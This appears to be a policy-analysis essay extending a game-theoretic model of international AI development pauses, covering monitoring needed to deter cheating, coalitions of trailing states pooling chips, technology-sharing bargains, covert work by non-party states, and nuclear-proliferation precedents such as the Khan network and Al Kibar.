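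How far this carries over to AI depends on how the leader responds to cheating. Sanctions, or cutting off a country's chip supply, require the leader to name the culprit. In Gan's game, the leader responds by restarting development, which hurts every rival whether it cheated or not. Doubt about who cheated weakens this threat less, because the leader can carry it out without knowing. But restarting would also end the agreement for the countries that complied, and they would have good reason to object.

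### Rivals that are nearly equal

A five-month window is not extreme. Gan keeps the follower six months behind the leader but has it keep pace through more research of its own and less diffusion.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Monitoring to deter, compared with the main example | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 1 | 18.9 |
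| 0.27 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71, no diffusion | 6.0 | 2.0 | never |
| 1.00, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.7 | never |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start.

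For followers without diffusion, Gan derives a formula that combines the lag and the computing power. At the start of a pause it can be written as

T = (12 / ln 2) × ln[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ]

where L is the lag in months of full-speed progress and κ is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's. A quarter of the computing power gives a κ of one half.

A leader with several rivals should set its standard by the one that would catch up soonest, which may not be the runner-up. By the formula, a rival eight months behind with the same computing power as the leader catches up in about 5.5 months, while a rival six months behind with a quarter of that power takes about 8.0. At Gan's prices, an agreement can start only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind with equal computing power, 7.3 with half, or 4.9 with a quarter. Real followers also copy the leader's methods, so these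 lags suit a rival that the leader has largely cut off from them.

Rivals of equal capability have no response window as defined so far, but a cheater that is only one week ahead has probably gained very little. Gan therefore asks how far ahead a cheater must get before the others can no longer recover. Gan expresses this decisive lead as the progress a laboratory makes in the first Δ months of full-speed development. The window equals Δ at the start of a pause and shrinks as chips accumulate. If Δ is 6 months, an agreement between two equals never works. At 9 months it works until month 5.7, at 12 until month 12.4, and at 18, the entire period Gan models, until month 22.8. Two equals need a Δ of 15.5 months to do as well as the leader and follower in the main example.

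The critical window depends on the stakes as well as on distance. If the leader would win 55% of strategic control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower has less to lose if an agreement collapses and is more tempted to break out. The critical window then rises from 6.89 to 8.94 months, and at 60% it is 11.15 months. Between two countries with equal windows, an even split gives the shortest critical window. With three countries, even an equal split leaves each with less than half.

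### Three countries with equal shares

Gan does not work out a three-country case, but the payoff formulas extend to one. Suppose each of three countries would get a third of the control in a race or a compliant pause, and keep every other number from the two-country example, including the 40% chance of catastrophe when everyone races. The payoffs to each country are then:

- all comply: 0.9 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.2 = 1.9
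- it breaks out unanswered: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- all race: 0.6 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.8 = 0.6
- it waits while one rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Cooperation is worth less with several rivals than with one because each country's share of control is smaller, but a successful cheater still takes everything. The temptation to cheat rises from 0.383 to ln(2.6/1.3) = ln 2 = 0.693. To deter a cheater, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching it in time, up from 32% with two countries. Cooperation also gains each country only 1.3 over racing, so it is worthwhile only if there are at most 1.3/27 = 0.048 findings a month. The critical window is 0.693/0.048, or about 14.4 months, more than double the 6.89 months for two countries.

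With a 12-month window, three equal countries could not start an agreement unless monitoring became about a sixth cheaper. This assumes that monitoring still costs each country 27, which is reasonable if three countries share the cost of watching three programmes, as two countries shared the cost of watching two. If each country had to watch both rivals with its own inspectors, the cost would double and the critical window would be about 29 months.

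The threat to restart also weakens. With two countries, racing after a violation was clearly better than waiting. Here, the two compliant countries get 0.6 each whether they both restart or both wait, because restarting would recover strategic control worth 0.8 but add development costs and risk that also total 0.8. The threat is only barely credible, and any increase in the danger of a race would make it not credible.

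A three-way race may well be more dangerous than a two-way race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each have a randomly drawn capability and choose a level of safety. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster. Suppose that capability and risk-taking matter equally and that each team sees a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance is 50%, 67% and 80%.

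If the risk of a three-way race rises to 50%, the value of racing drops to 0.37. Cooperation then gains more over racing, so the countries will pay for more monitoring, and a cheater who gets caught loses more. The critical window falls to about 10.8 months, assuming the two compliant countries would carry out their threat to race. But if those two act together, they now prefer waiting, which is worth 0.6 to each. They would not carry out the threat, so no amount of monitoring would deter a cheater.

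| | Two countries, race risk 40% | Three countries, race risk 40% | Three countries, race risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Unanswered breakout | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Everyone races | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Waiting while one rival advances | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Temptation ξ | 0.383 | 0.693 | 0.614 |
| Critical window (months) | 6.89 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Is a joint restart worth it? | yes | exactly break-even | no |

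These results assume that both compliant countries restart or neither does. If they decide separately, the threat to restart is more credible. Suppose a two-way race still carries a 40% risk and the racers split control evenly. A country that restarts alone then gets 1.0, compared with 0.6 if both wait. If a three-way race also carries a 40% risk, the other compliant country gets 0.6 by joining and 0.4 by standing aside. Both therefore restart, although each gets the same 0.6 as if both had waited.

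At 50%, the third country gets 0.4 by standing aside and 0.37 by joining the race, so only one compliant country restarts. A cheater can therefore expect a two-way race worth 1.0 instead of a three-way race worth 0.37, and the temptation to cheat rises to ln(2.2/0.9) = 0.89. With a 12-month window, deterring it would take 0.074 findings a month, more than twice the rate in the two-country example. The two compliant countries would also have to settle which of them restarts, and each would prefer to be the one that does.

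### Whether more near-equals make a decisive lead harder to win

Every extension so far has assumed that an unanswered cheater wins complete control, which may be wrong when there are several strong competitors. A country that gets ahead of one rival might dominate it, but dominating three or four at once, each with its own chips, researchers and armed forces, could be much harder. If so, extra rivals lower the reward for cheating and make the agreement easier to keep.

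In the three-country example above, a breakout that wins a share *s* of control is worth 3.2*s*. If an unanswered cheater wins 91% of control instead of 100%, the critical window falls from 14.4 to 12 months. If it wins 75%, the window falls to 6.9 months, the same as in the two-country case. Below 59%, cheating is worth less than complying, so no monitoring is needed to deter it. A fairly small drop in the prize therefore offsets the whole effect of adding a third country, at least at a race risk of 40%.

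Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar effect in a two-country model of a moratorium on superintelligence. They measure the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. With two equal countries, little uncertainty about who would win and an advantage of 1, their formula makes pausing the best reply to the other country's pause only if losing control of the technology is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At 0.7, that threshold drops to about 0.8. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also finds that, under most of the conditions it covers, races are more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide them.

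Neither result shows that adding competitors makes a lead less decisive. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. Their own model has only two players, so they infer this from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two identical players, but acknowledges that firms and smaller states may take part in the actual race.

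The argument also depends on what superintelligence would do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that at most one party could win an AI race, and that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the current system of independent states with a hierarchy. If so, a successful cheater would gain all the control, however many rivals it had. The paper also says that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt, in which case the rivals could keep some control.

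During a pause, having several rivals instead of one does little to slow a cheater's secret programme. The compliant countries have all stopped, so a cheater that gets six months ahead of one is also six months ahead of every other country at the same level. The other countries make its lead less valuable only if they can respond afterwards, such as by restarting quickly or combining their computing power.

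In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where capabilities are random, the average gap between the best team and the next is a third of the range of capabilities with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five. A smaller lead is less likely to be decisive, but it also gives the leader less time before someone passes it.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a case where extra teams make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When capability matters five times as much as risk-taking and hostility between teams is moderate, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When capability and risk-taking matter equally, the chance rises from 56% to 72%. The safer case depends on secrecy about capabilities,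 which inspections would reduce.

According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that openness leads countries to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but those that learn they are close may cut corners on safety to win. Openness does more harm than good only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

Two equally capable countries can start an agreement only if the decisive lead Δ, the lead a cheater must open up, is at least 6.89 months. Three equals need a Δ of at least 14.4 months, at a race risk of 40% and the same monitoring cost. A third country of nearly equal capability therefore helps only if it more than doubles Δ or reduces the share of control that such a lead would bring. The race models don't include estimates of either effect, and both depend on what the other countries could do once they discovered the cheating.

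## When trailing states pool their computing power and research

The calculations so far used a separate response window for each rival. When trailing states work together, the leader has a single window, and it is shorter than the window for any one of them alone. A leader with enough time to respond to each of three followers separately may not have enough to respond to their joint project.

### What states can combine

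Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the easiest thing to share because a copy costs almost nothing. Sharing them brings every member of a coalition up to the level of its most advanced one. Under Gan's formula for followers without diffusion, a state 12 months behind the leader with a quarter of its computing power needs 12 months to catch up. If an ally only 6 months behind hands over its best model, the first state needs 8 months. If the ally also has a quarter of the leader's computing power and the two run one programme, they need 6 months.

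Stolen weights spread in the same way. If one member steals the leader's newest model and shares it, the whole coalition catches up immediately and the leader has no response window. A stolen model does not come with the skills and code for training its successor, though, so the coalition would be in a weaker position than the formula implies.

Chips are harder to combine, but states have a strong financial reason to try. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project by mid-sized economies outside the United States and China. A training run costs the same however many people use the resulting model, while the cost of running models grows with the number of users in each country. The paper projects that the hardware for the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Three states could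 split that for about $7 billion each, instead of each paying the full price for much the same model. Countries cannot easily send one another electricity over long distances, so members with little spare power would have to put their chips on another member's territory.

Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people born in those countries who now work at American laboratories, so the plan depends on persuading many of them to go home. The *Blueprint* attributes Meta's struggle to reach the frontier partly to a shortage of leading researchers, although Meta had plenty of chips and data. A coalition that pooled only chips could have the same problem. Pooling data matters less, because most of it is already public and members would mainly be sharing the cost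 of having experts label the rest.

### Three states with a quarter of the leader's computing power each

Gan applies the no-diffusion formula to a single follower, but the formula extends to a coalition if the members' chips are counted as one stock. Suppose several states are each six months behind the leader and each has a quarter of its computing power.

| States in the joint project | Combined computing power, as a share of the leader's | Months to catch up | Findings a month to deter | Share of chips the project must waste to need 6.89 months |
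|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8.0 | 0.048 | – |
| 2 | 50% | 6.0 | 0.064 | 28% |
| 3 | 75% | 5.0 | 0.076 | 52% |
| 4 | 100% | 4.4 | 0.086 | 64% |

A state acting alone needs 8.0 months to break out, longer than the critical window of 6.89 months, but two states that pool their chips need less than that. Deterring three takes 0.076 findings a month, more than the 0.056 that the countries in Gan's example will pay for. If inspectors set their effort by the eight months that each state would need alone, a joint breakout succeeds 79% of the time. If the coalition behaves as one player with Gan's payoffs, cheating is then worth about 2.7 to it and complying 2.5.

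Three states would have to waste about half of their combined chips before the window was long enough again. They might well waste some, because their chips differ, sit in distant data centres or stand idle while the members argue, but half is a lot. Waste also protects the leader less than one might expect, because quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed. Tripling the chips therefore makes research 1.7 times as fast, and losing half of them slows it by only 29%.

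A delay in pooling may protect the leader better. If the members start combining their chips only when the breach begins and need two months to do it, the leader's window returns to seven months. States that already run an open joint project would avoid that delay, so a leader has reason to treat them as a single rival even while all of them comply.

The example is flawed because, without diffusion, a follower needs half of the leader's computing power to keep pace. A state with a quarter would not stay six months behind unless it was learning from the leader. If diffusion supplies half of each state's progress when the leader halts, the simpler formula that includes diffusion gives 8.3 months for one state and 5.5 for three together, and the three would have to waste about 45% of their chips to need 6.89 months, so the result barely changes. The starting point was fragile either way, since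 under the no-diffusion formula a lone follower's window also drops below 6.89 months after about three months of compliance because chips accumulate.

### Whether any real coalition has enough chips

No trailing state has as much as a quarter of American AI computing power. The *Blueprint* puts the American share of the world total at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. By those figures China would have a fifth of the American total, while the later estimate by 80,000 Hours is a sixteenth.

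According to the *Blueprint*'s figures, all countries outside the United States together have a third as much computing power as the United States. If they pooled everything, wasted nothing and started six months behind, they would need about 7.1 months to catch up, slightly longer than the critical window. Without China, they would have about 13% as much as the United States and would need about 10 months. Even that estimate assumes they start from the best open Chinese model, because few of them have a comparable model of their own.

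These numbers are rough, and the margin in the first case is so thin that a modest error would reverse it. The leader's advantage will probably grow. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The *Blueprint* puts American capacity in October 2025 at about 1.1 million chips, measured in Nvidia H100s. If that doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it will be 16 times as large two years later, and the five European sites will have about 3% as much. That share would be several times higher if each new chip did the work of several H100s, but still far below a quarter.

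A leader with 75% of the world's chips can therefore worry less about a coalition of middle powers (states with substantial resources but no leading AI laboratory) than about China using other countries' chips. Chinese firms have done this by renting data centres elsewhere in Asia. A firm that rents chips keeps the model it trains, so renting avoids most of the bargaining that a joint project would need, though the host or the US government can end the lease.

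### Why trailing states might not pool

Several proposals would have middle powers build models together. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that the European Union recruit countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share development costs and research. It concedes that catching up with the United States or China would probably cost any one of them too much, and suggests that part of the answer may be a different technical approach. Abecassis and colleagues are more confident. They think existing and planned chips would probably be enough to produce a frontier model within a few years, although keeping up afterwards would take much more investment.

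Others advise against trying. A newsletter from Forethought recommends that middle powers build factories, robots and semiconductors instead, because catching up with American AI looks very hard. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) recommends that countries like Britain and Canada cooperate on using models that are near the frontier rather than at it. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes years in which middle powers failed to get close to the frontier, and still thinks their best chance lies in secure access to American AI. But he doubts this will always work, because in 2026 the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model, for domestic reasons, and American allies lost access as a side effect. If that happens often, a shared project starts to look worthwhile.

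Such a project would depend on the leader for its hardware. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design most AI chips, as the research institute MIRI notes in its case for an international halt to superintelligence. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Renting chips abroad would solve this only temporarily, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that it leaves members more vulnerable over time. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could threaten the leader's supply in return. That would give it strong leverage, though states that rely on American protection may hesitate to use it.

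The United States is also recruiting the same countries. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), 35 countries signed a declaration in June under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies for AI. Its members include the European Union and every other country that the European Council on Foreign Relations names for its club except Canada. Some states may try to join both. Brookings, the American think tank, proposes that middle powers buy one another's AI products, inside Pax Silica where interests converge and alongside it where they need independent capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allies help fund frontier clusters in a partnership that the United States would lead. Each state that pools with the leader makes the trailing coalition smaller. In the example above, losing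 one of three members lengthens the window from 5.0 months to 6.0.

The members would also have to agree on who controls the result. Suppose that under an agreement the leader expects half of strategic control and three trailing states expect a sixth each. With Gan's other payoffs, complying is worth 1.3 to each of the three. A state that breaks out alone and keeps all control gets 3.2. If the three break out together and split both the control and the development costs, each gets 1.6, so a joint breakout tempts them far less than a solo one.

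That split is hard to enforce. Any member can copy the weights and leave, and the one with the data centre on its soil can lock the others out. A state that suspects this will expect less than 1.6 and may do better by complying. Distrust among the members therefore protects the leader, unless one member is strong enough to take over the project and the others have no better option.

### Finding a joint project, and coalitions that want restraint

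Pooling shortens the window from 8.0 months to 5.0, so inspectors need about 1.6 times as many findings to deter three states together as to deter one. They may well get that many from a joint project, because governments have to negotiate it, chips or data have to cross borders, and staff from several countries have to know about it. If inspectors picked up traces of the project in each of three countries as often as they would pick up traces of a solo programme in one, they would have nearly twice the findings they need. But if two members only paid for a cluster in the third, inspectors might find little more than they would in a solo programme.

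Secrecy also adds to the waste, because members who cannot speak openly about a project will find it harder to hire, order equipment and check that their partners are contributing. An open project avoids these problems but gives the leader plenty of warning, so the leader can decide how much monitoring it wants before the project gets far. The dangerous case is an open civilian partnership that turns to secret work after its members have combined their chips and staff.

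Trailing states can also work together to slow the leader down. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the European Union jointly called in October for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Britain. Chatham House notes that the statement is only a call to action. The Astralis Foundation's funding call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that such countries could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that help verify agreements between the great powers.

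It is doubtful that trailing states could do much to restrain anyone, even together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a state without a frontier developer cannot regulate a model's creation, though it can set conditions for selling or using the model in its own market. It also reports Leicht's view that using those rules to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now counterproductive. Controlling the chip supply would have more force, which is why MIRI's plan counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among its key members. But that plan also needs the United States and China to join, so trailing states could not use it to restrain a leader that refuses.

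How much undetected cheating a leader can tolerate may depend more on what a coalition wants than on its size. Three states that mainly fear an uncontrolled race have less reason to cheat, and they lose more if their own cheating starts one. But a leader cannot observe those motives directly, and a new government could decide to race using the chips and data centres it inherits.

### Keeping laggards out of the race by sharing technology

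A leader can also offer trailing states something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models such an offer as a game between two states that build up stocks of AI knowledge. Research has a cost each period and may lead to a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. One of them reaches "transformative AI" at a level of knowledge that neither knows in advance, and from then on the winner benefits and the loser is harmed.

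Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the laggard keeps advancing but the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard saves the cost of research and avoids repeating the leader's accidents, while the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first.

*The IAEA Solution* concludes that when the rewards for coming first are high, the leader and the laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In one numerical example, both accept the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. When it is one behind, its chance of winning is good enough that it would rather race. When it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. The stakes have to be high because the leader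 shares only out of fear of losing. If the penalty for losing in the same example is 1 a period instead of 4, the leader never shares, however close the laggard is.

The result holds only when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a hopeless laggard would keep doing research, but not too valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind drops out or takes a deal, so a large gap is enough to avoid the race. If they are worth too much, no gap prevents the race.

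Stafford and Trager's model has only two players, but it suggests that pooling could make a deal either more or less likely. A leader has no reason to share with three states that are each too far behind to worry it. Together they would be a more serious threat, and the leader might offer terms. If each was already close enough to get a deal, pooling might improve their odds of winning so much that they turned the deal down.

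The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, shows trailing states bargaining as a group. By the end of 1966, Washington and Moscow had agreed to bar the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and those without. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of the objectors could build such weapons within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 committed its parties to share civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager take this as an example of a gap in the right range, since the objectors' threat to build weapons was credible but most of them were not too close to having one. They acknowledge that some historians dispute how far the United States meant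 the sharing of technology as a trade, and that civilian help may have made some recipients more likely to seek a bomb.

Offering laggards money to stop racing often fails where sharing technology works. The leader's advantage grows while it pays, and once a laggard is too far behind to race, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honor the deal.

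The bargain can also survive some undetected cheating. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do secret research that only an accident would reveal. The deal still holds under some conditions, for example when transformative AI is probably far off or accidents are likely or severe. They suggest that leaving room for a little cheating could persuade laggards to sign agreements they would otherwise refuse, while large-scale cheating would probably show up in hiring and purchases.

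Sharing capability research works less well during a pause, because a leader that has stopped making discoveries has nothing new to stay ahead with, and anything it shares narrows the gap. For a follower six months behind with a quarter of the leader's computing power, cutting the lag by one month shortens the window by about a month. Sharing safety research avoids this problem, because in Gan's model safety knowledge does not speed up a follower's progress.

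MIRI suggests another inducement, giving members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses. Access leaves the follower's own capability unchanged, but the owner can withdraw it, as American allies learned when they lost Fable 5. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps the deal because the follower could resume racing, and a state that accepts access instead of knowledge slowly loses that ability.

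## Covert development by states outside the agreement

Some states will refuse every inducement to join, and others will never be offered any. A state that has not accepted an agreement's limits breaks no promise by continuing to develop AI, and inspectors have no right to enter its data centres. A leader with a safe margin over its main rival can therefore still lose that margin if a state outside the agreement closes the gap.

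Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China halted together and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That is about twice as long as the main rival needs in Gan's example, so third states seem to be the smaller worry, but a third state could eliminate the leader's margin without becoming a leading AI power.

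### Four routes through a third state

Suppose the leader and its main rival have both halted, and the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the first day. A third state has accepted no limits.

The third state might overtake the leader by itself. If that would take eight months, the leader has that long to find the third state's programme and respond.

The third state might also give its results to the rival, which would then have to install the model, learn to run it and start building on it. If that takes a month, the rival reaches the leader's level after nine months instead of 12. This matters even if the leader would not mind the third state itself having such a model.

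The rival could hide its own work on the third state's territory. Chinese firms already rent data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the Gulf states are building very large ones with American chips. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the Saudi and Emirati deals differ widely in how they divide operational control between the American side and the host. If hidden sites abroad doubled the rival's usable chips, its own research would run about 1.4 times as fast by Gan's rule, and its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 10 in the simple version of Gan's formula.

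Finally, the third state's progress might persuade a party to leave the agreement or start cheating. This makes a breach more likely but not faster. However, if the rival watches the third state advance for a year before it starts cheating, the rival's catch-up time will have fallen to 8.6 months, because chips will have accumulated during that year.

### The shortest route sets the window

The leader loses its position when the fastest route succeeds, so its response window at the start of the pause is

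w = min(T_R, T_N, T_N + h, T_H) − r

where T_R is the rival's catch-up time alone, T_N is the third state's, h is the time a handover takes, T_H is the rival's catch-up time with hidden chips abroad, and r is the time the leader needs to restart. With r set to zero, as in Gan's main example, the window is the smallest of 12, 8, 9 and 10 months. A leader that fears only its rival can leave out T_N, and its window is nine months.

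Deterring a cheater over nine months takes 0.043 findings a month instead of 0.032, a third more. Slowing the rival down does not help, because the window would still be nine months even if sanctions stretched the rival's own catch-up time from 12 months to 18.

A slower route can be more likely to succeed than the fastest one, because inspectors can see some routes better than others. Suppose monitoring would produce an average of 0.056 findings a month against the rival at home, 0.02 against the third state's own laboratory and 0.01 against a rented hall abroad that looks like any other data centre. The rival would then escape detection 51% of the time by working at home, 84% of the time through a handover to the third state's laboratory and 90% of the time by working in the rented hall, although the rented hall takes a month longer than the handover.

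Uncertainty about third states also shortens the window. Suppose the rival needs exactly 12 months, and a handover from a third state is equally likely to come after six months or 18. The handover also takes 12 months on average, but the first of the two events comes after an average of nine. With three such states whose timings are independent, the average falls to 6.75 months. A government that plans around each country's average will overestimate its window, and the error grows with the number of countries.

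A slow third state becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts, because it never stopped development, whereas the rival starts only when it begins to cheat. The table assumes that the third state began on the first day, needs 24 months (the "couple of years" that Scher and colleagues expect) and takes one more month to hand over its results. The figures for the rival are Gan's.

| Months into the pause | Months a rival that starts cheating now would need alone | Months until the third state's results reach the rival |
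|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 25 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 19 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 13 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 7 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1 |

From about month 18, the third state is the faster route. The leader has had longer to find the programme, and a detection rate of only 0.015 a month would deter one that takes 25 months, assuming the third state is as tempted as Gan's follower and would lose as much if caught. But even at 0.02 a month, the leader has only a 30% chance of finding the programme by month 18. If it finds the programme in month 23, it has two months to act before the programme is complete.

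### How many chips a third state needs

Eight months is a low estimate of how long the third state in the example would need to catch up. By Gan's formula for followers without diffusion, a state six months behind needs a quarter of the leader's computing power to catch up that fast, and the European Union has only about a fifteenth.

The formula also assumes that the follower's chip stock doubles every six months. An agreement that controlled chip exports could stop that growth. With a fixed stock, the follower's research speed stays constant, and catch-up time becomes

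T = (12 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ

where L is the lag in months and κ is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's, as before.

| Third state's chips, as a share of the leader's | Months to catch up if its stock keeps doubling | Months to catch up if its stock is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| 7% (about the EU's share) | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 23.7 | 50.7 |

In all three rows, the state starts six months behind, roughly where it would be if it began from the best open Chinese model. With a one-month handover, the third state shortens the rival's 12-month route only if it has at least 11% of the leader's chips. If its chip stock is frozen, it needs at least 21%.

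On these figures, no single state outside the agreement shortens the window on the first day, and cutting off its chip supply gives the leader a lot of extra time. Diffusion and theft could change that. The formula leaves out diffusion, so a state that learns from published research will catch up faster than the table shows. A state that steals the leader's newest model has no lag to close, which leaves only the time for the handover.

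### When an outsider's progress drives a party out

Gan's payoffs show how worried a party has to be about a non-party before it abandons an agreement. Suppose the non-party replaces the second country in Gan's game and nobody monitors it, while inspectors monitor the party making the decision at a rate a tenth above the minimum for deterrence.

If the non-party is not advancing, the party gets 2.5 by complying and about 2.44 by advancing in secret. If the non-party is advancing unseen, the party gets 0.6 by waiting and 1.0 by advancing too. Complying is better only while the chance that the non-party is advancing is below about one in eight, compared with 18% when inspectors watched both countries. Monitoring the party at 0.056 findings a month, the most the countries in Gan's model would pay for, raises the one-in-eight threshold to 48%. The threshold is 64% if the other country is monitored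 as well.

Leaving openly is much less attractive than cheating in secret. It starts a race, which is worth 1.0 to the party whatever the non-party is doing. Complying is better than that until the party is 79% sure that the non-party is advancing. A worried party will therefore be tempted to cheat in secret long before it is ready to leave openly.

These thresholds treat the non-party as at least as dangerous as a full rival, which few third states would be. Still, they suggest that withdrawal clauses address only part of the problem. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and if it then races for superintelligence, the members may act against it. The other members would therefore get a year's notice if a state left openly, but none if it secretly stopped complying.

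### The Khan network and the reactor at Al Kibar

There are examples in nuclear history of a state outside a treaty helping states inside it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home and used them to build up the enrichment programme of Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

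Khan's associates then sold the technology. They reached a deal with Iran in 1987 and later supplied North Korea and Libya. All three countries belonged to the treaty at the time. Libya also received documents describing how to build a warhead.

Khan's network operated for about 16 years before it was publicly exposed. By 2000, about 13 years after the network's deal with Iran, British intelligence had concluded that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. British and American agencies then watched the network for about three years to learn more. In October 2003, they had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy, and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

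In the second case, North Korea worked outside its own territory, helping Syria build a reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern Syrian desert. The design was similar to that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. American officials told the press in April 2008 that the two countries had probably been cooperating on nuclear matters since about 1997 and that construction started in 2001. For part of that time, international inspectors were at Yongbyon, checking that the reactor there stayed shut down. They had no reason to look in Syria, which belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had declared nothing at the site.

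American analysts noticed the Syrian building in satellite images in 2006 but could not tell what it was, because Syria had covered the reactor hall with false walls and a roof that hid its shape. Photographs taken inside the building settled the question in spring 2007, about six years after construction began. Israel bombed it that September, before it started operating. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

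| | Khan network | Al Kibar |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Khan's associates, based in non-party Pakistan | North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 |
| Recipients | Iran, Libya, North Korea | Syria |
| Time hidden | about 13 years from intelligence agencies, 16 from the public | about 6 years from the start of construction |
| How it was found | intelligence work, then the seizure of a ship | satellite images, then photographs from inside |
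| How it ended | Libya disarmed and Khan confessed | Israel destroyed the reactor |

The Khan network is a fairly close match for a handover. The Al Kibar case is the reverse of the hosting route, because the host had accepted the treaty's limits and the supplier was withdrawing from them. It still shows how a state can take part in forbidden work abroad while inspectors watch its facilities at home.

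One discovery in six years is a rate of about 0.014 a month, which gives a 12% chance of finding an AI programme within nine months. A single case cannot support a reliable estimate. This one is probably too high in that it leaves out any programmes that nobody has found, but it may be too low in that the agencies involved did not think they had only months.

A secret AI programme would differ from both cases because its finished product is a file. The seizure of centrifuge parts from a ship exposed Khan's network, and a reactor is a building that shows up in satellite images. A hidden data centre is also a building, but once a third state has trained a model, it could give the file away with no obvious shipment to seize.

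No party has yet left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because a state outside it got ahead. The nearest example involves India and Pakistan, neither of which had joined the treaty. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own on 28 May. Pakistan could respond in about two weeks because it had already developed its weapons. A party with a covert AI programme would be similarly prepared to respond to a state outside the agreement.

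### How the proposed agreements treat outsiders

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues focuses most on non-parties. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which could later admit others, and each could veto decisions. The treaty aims to bring in nearly every state through security, access to computing clusters and, where necessary, sanctions. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

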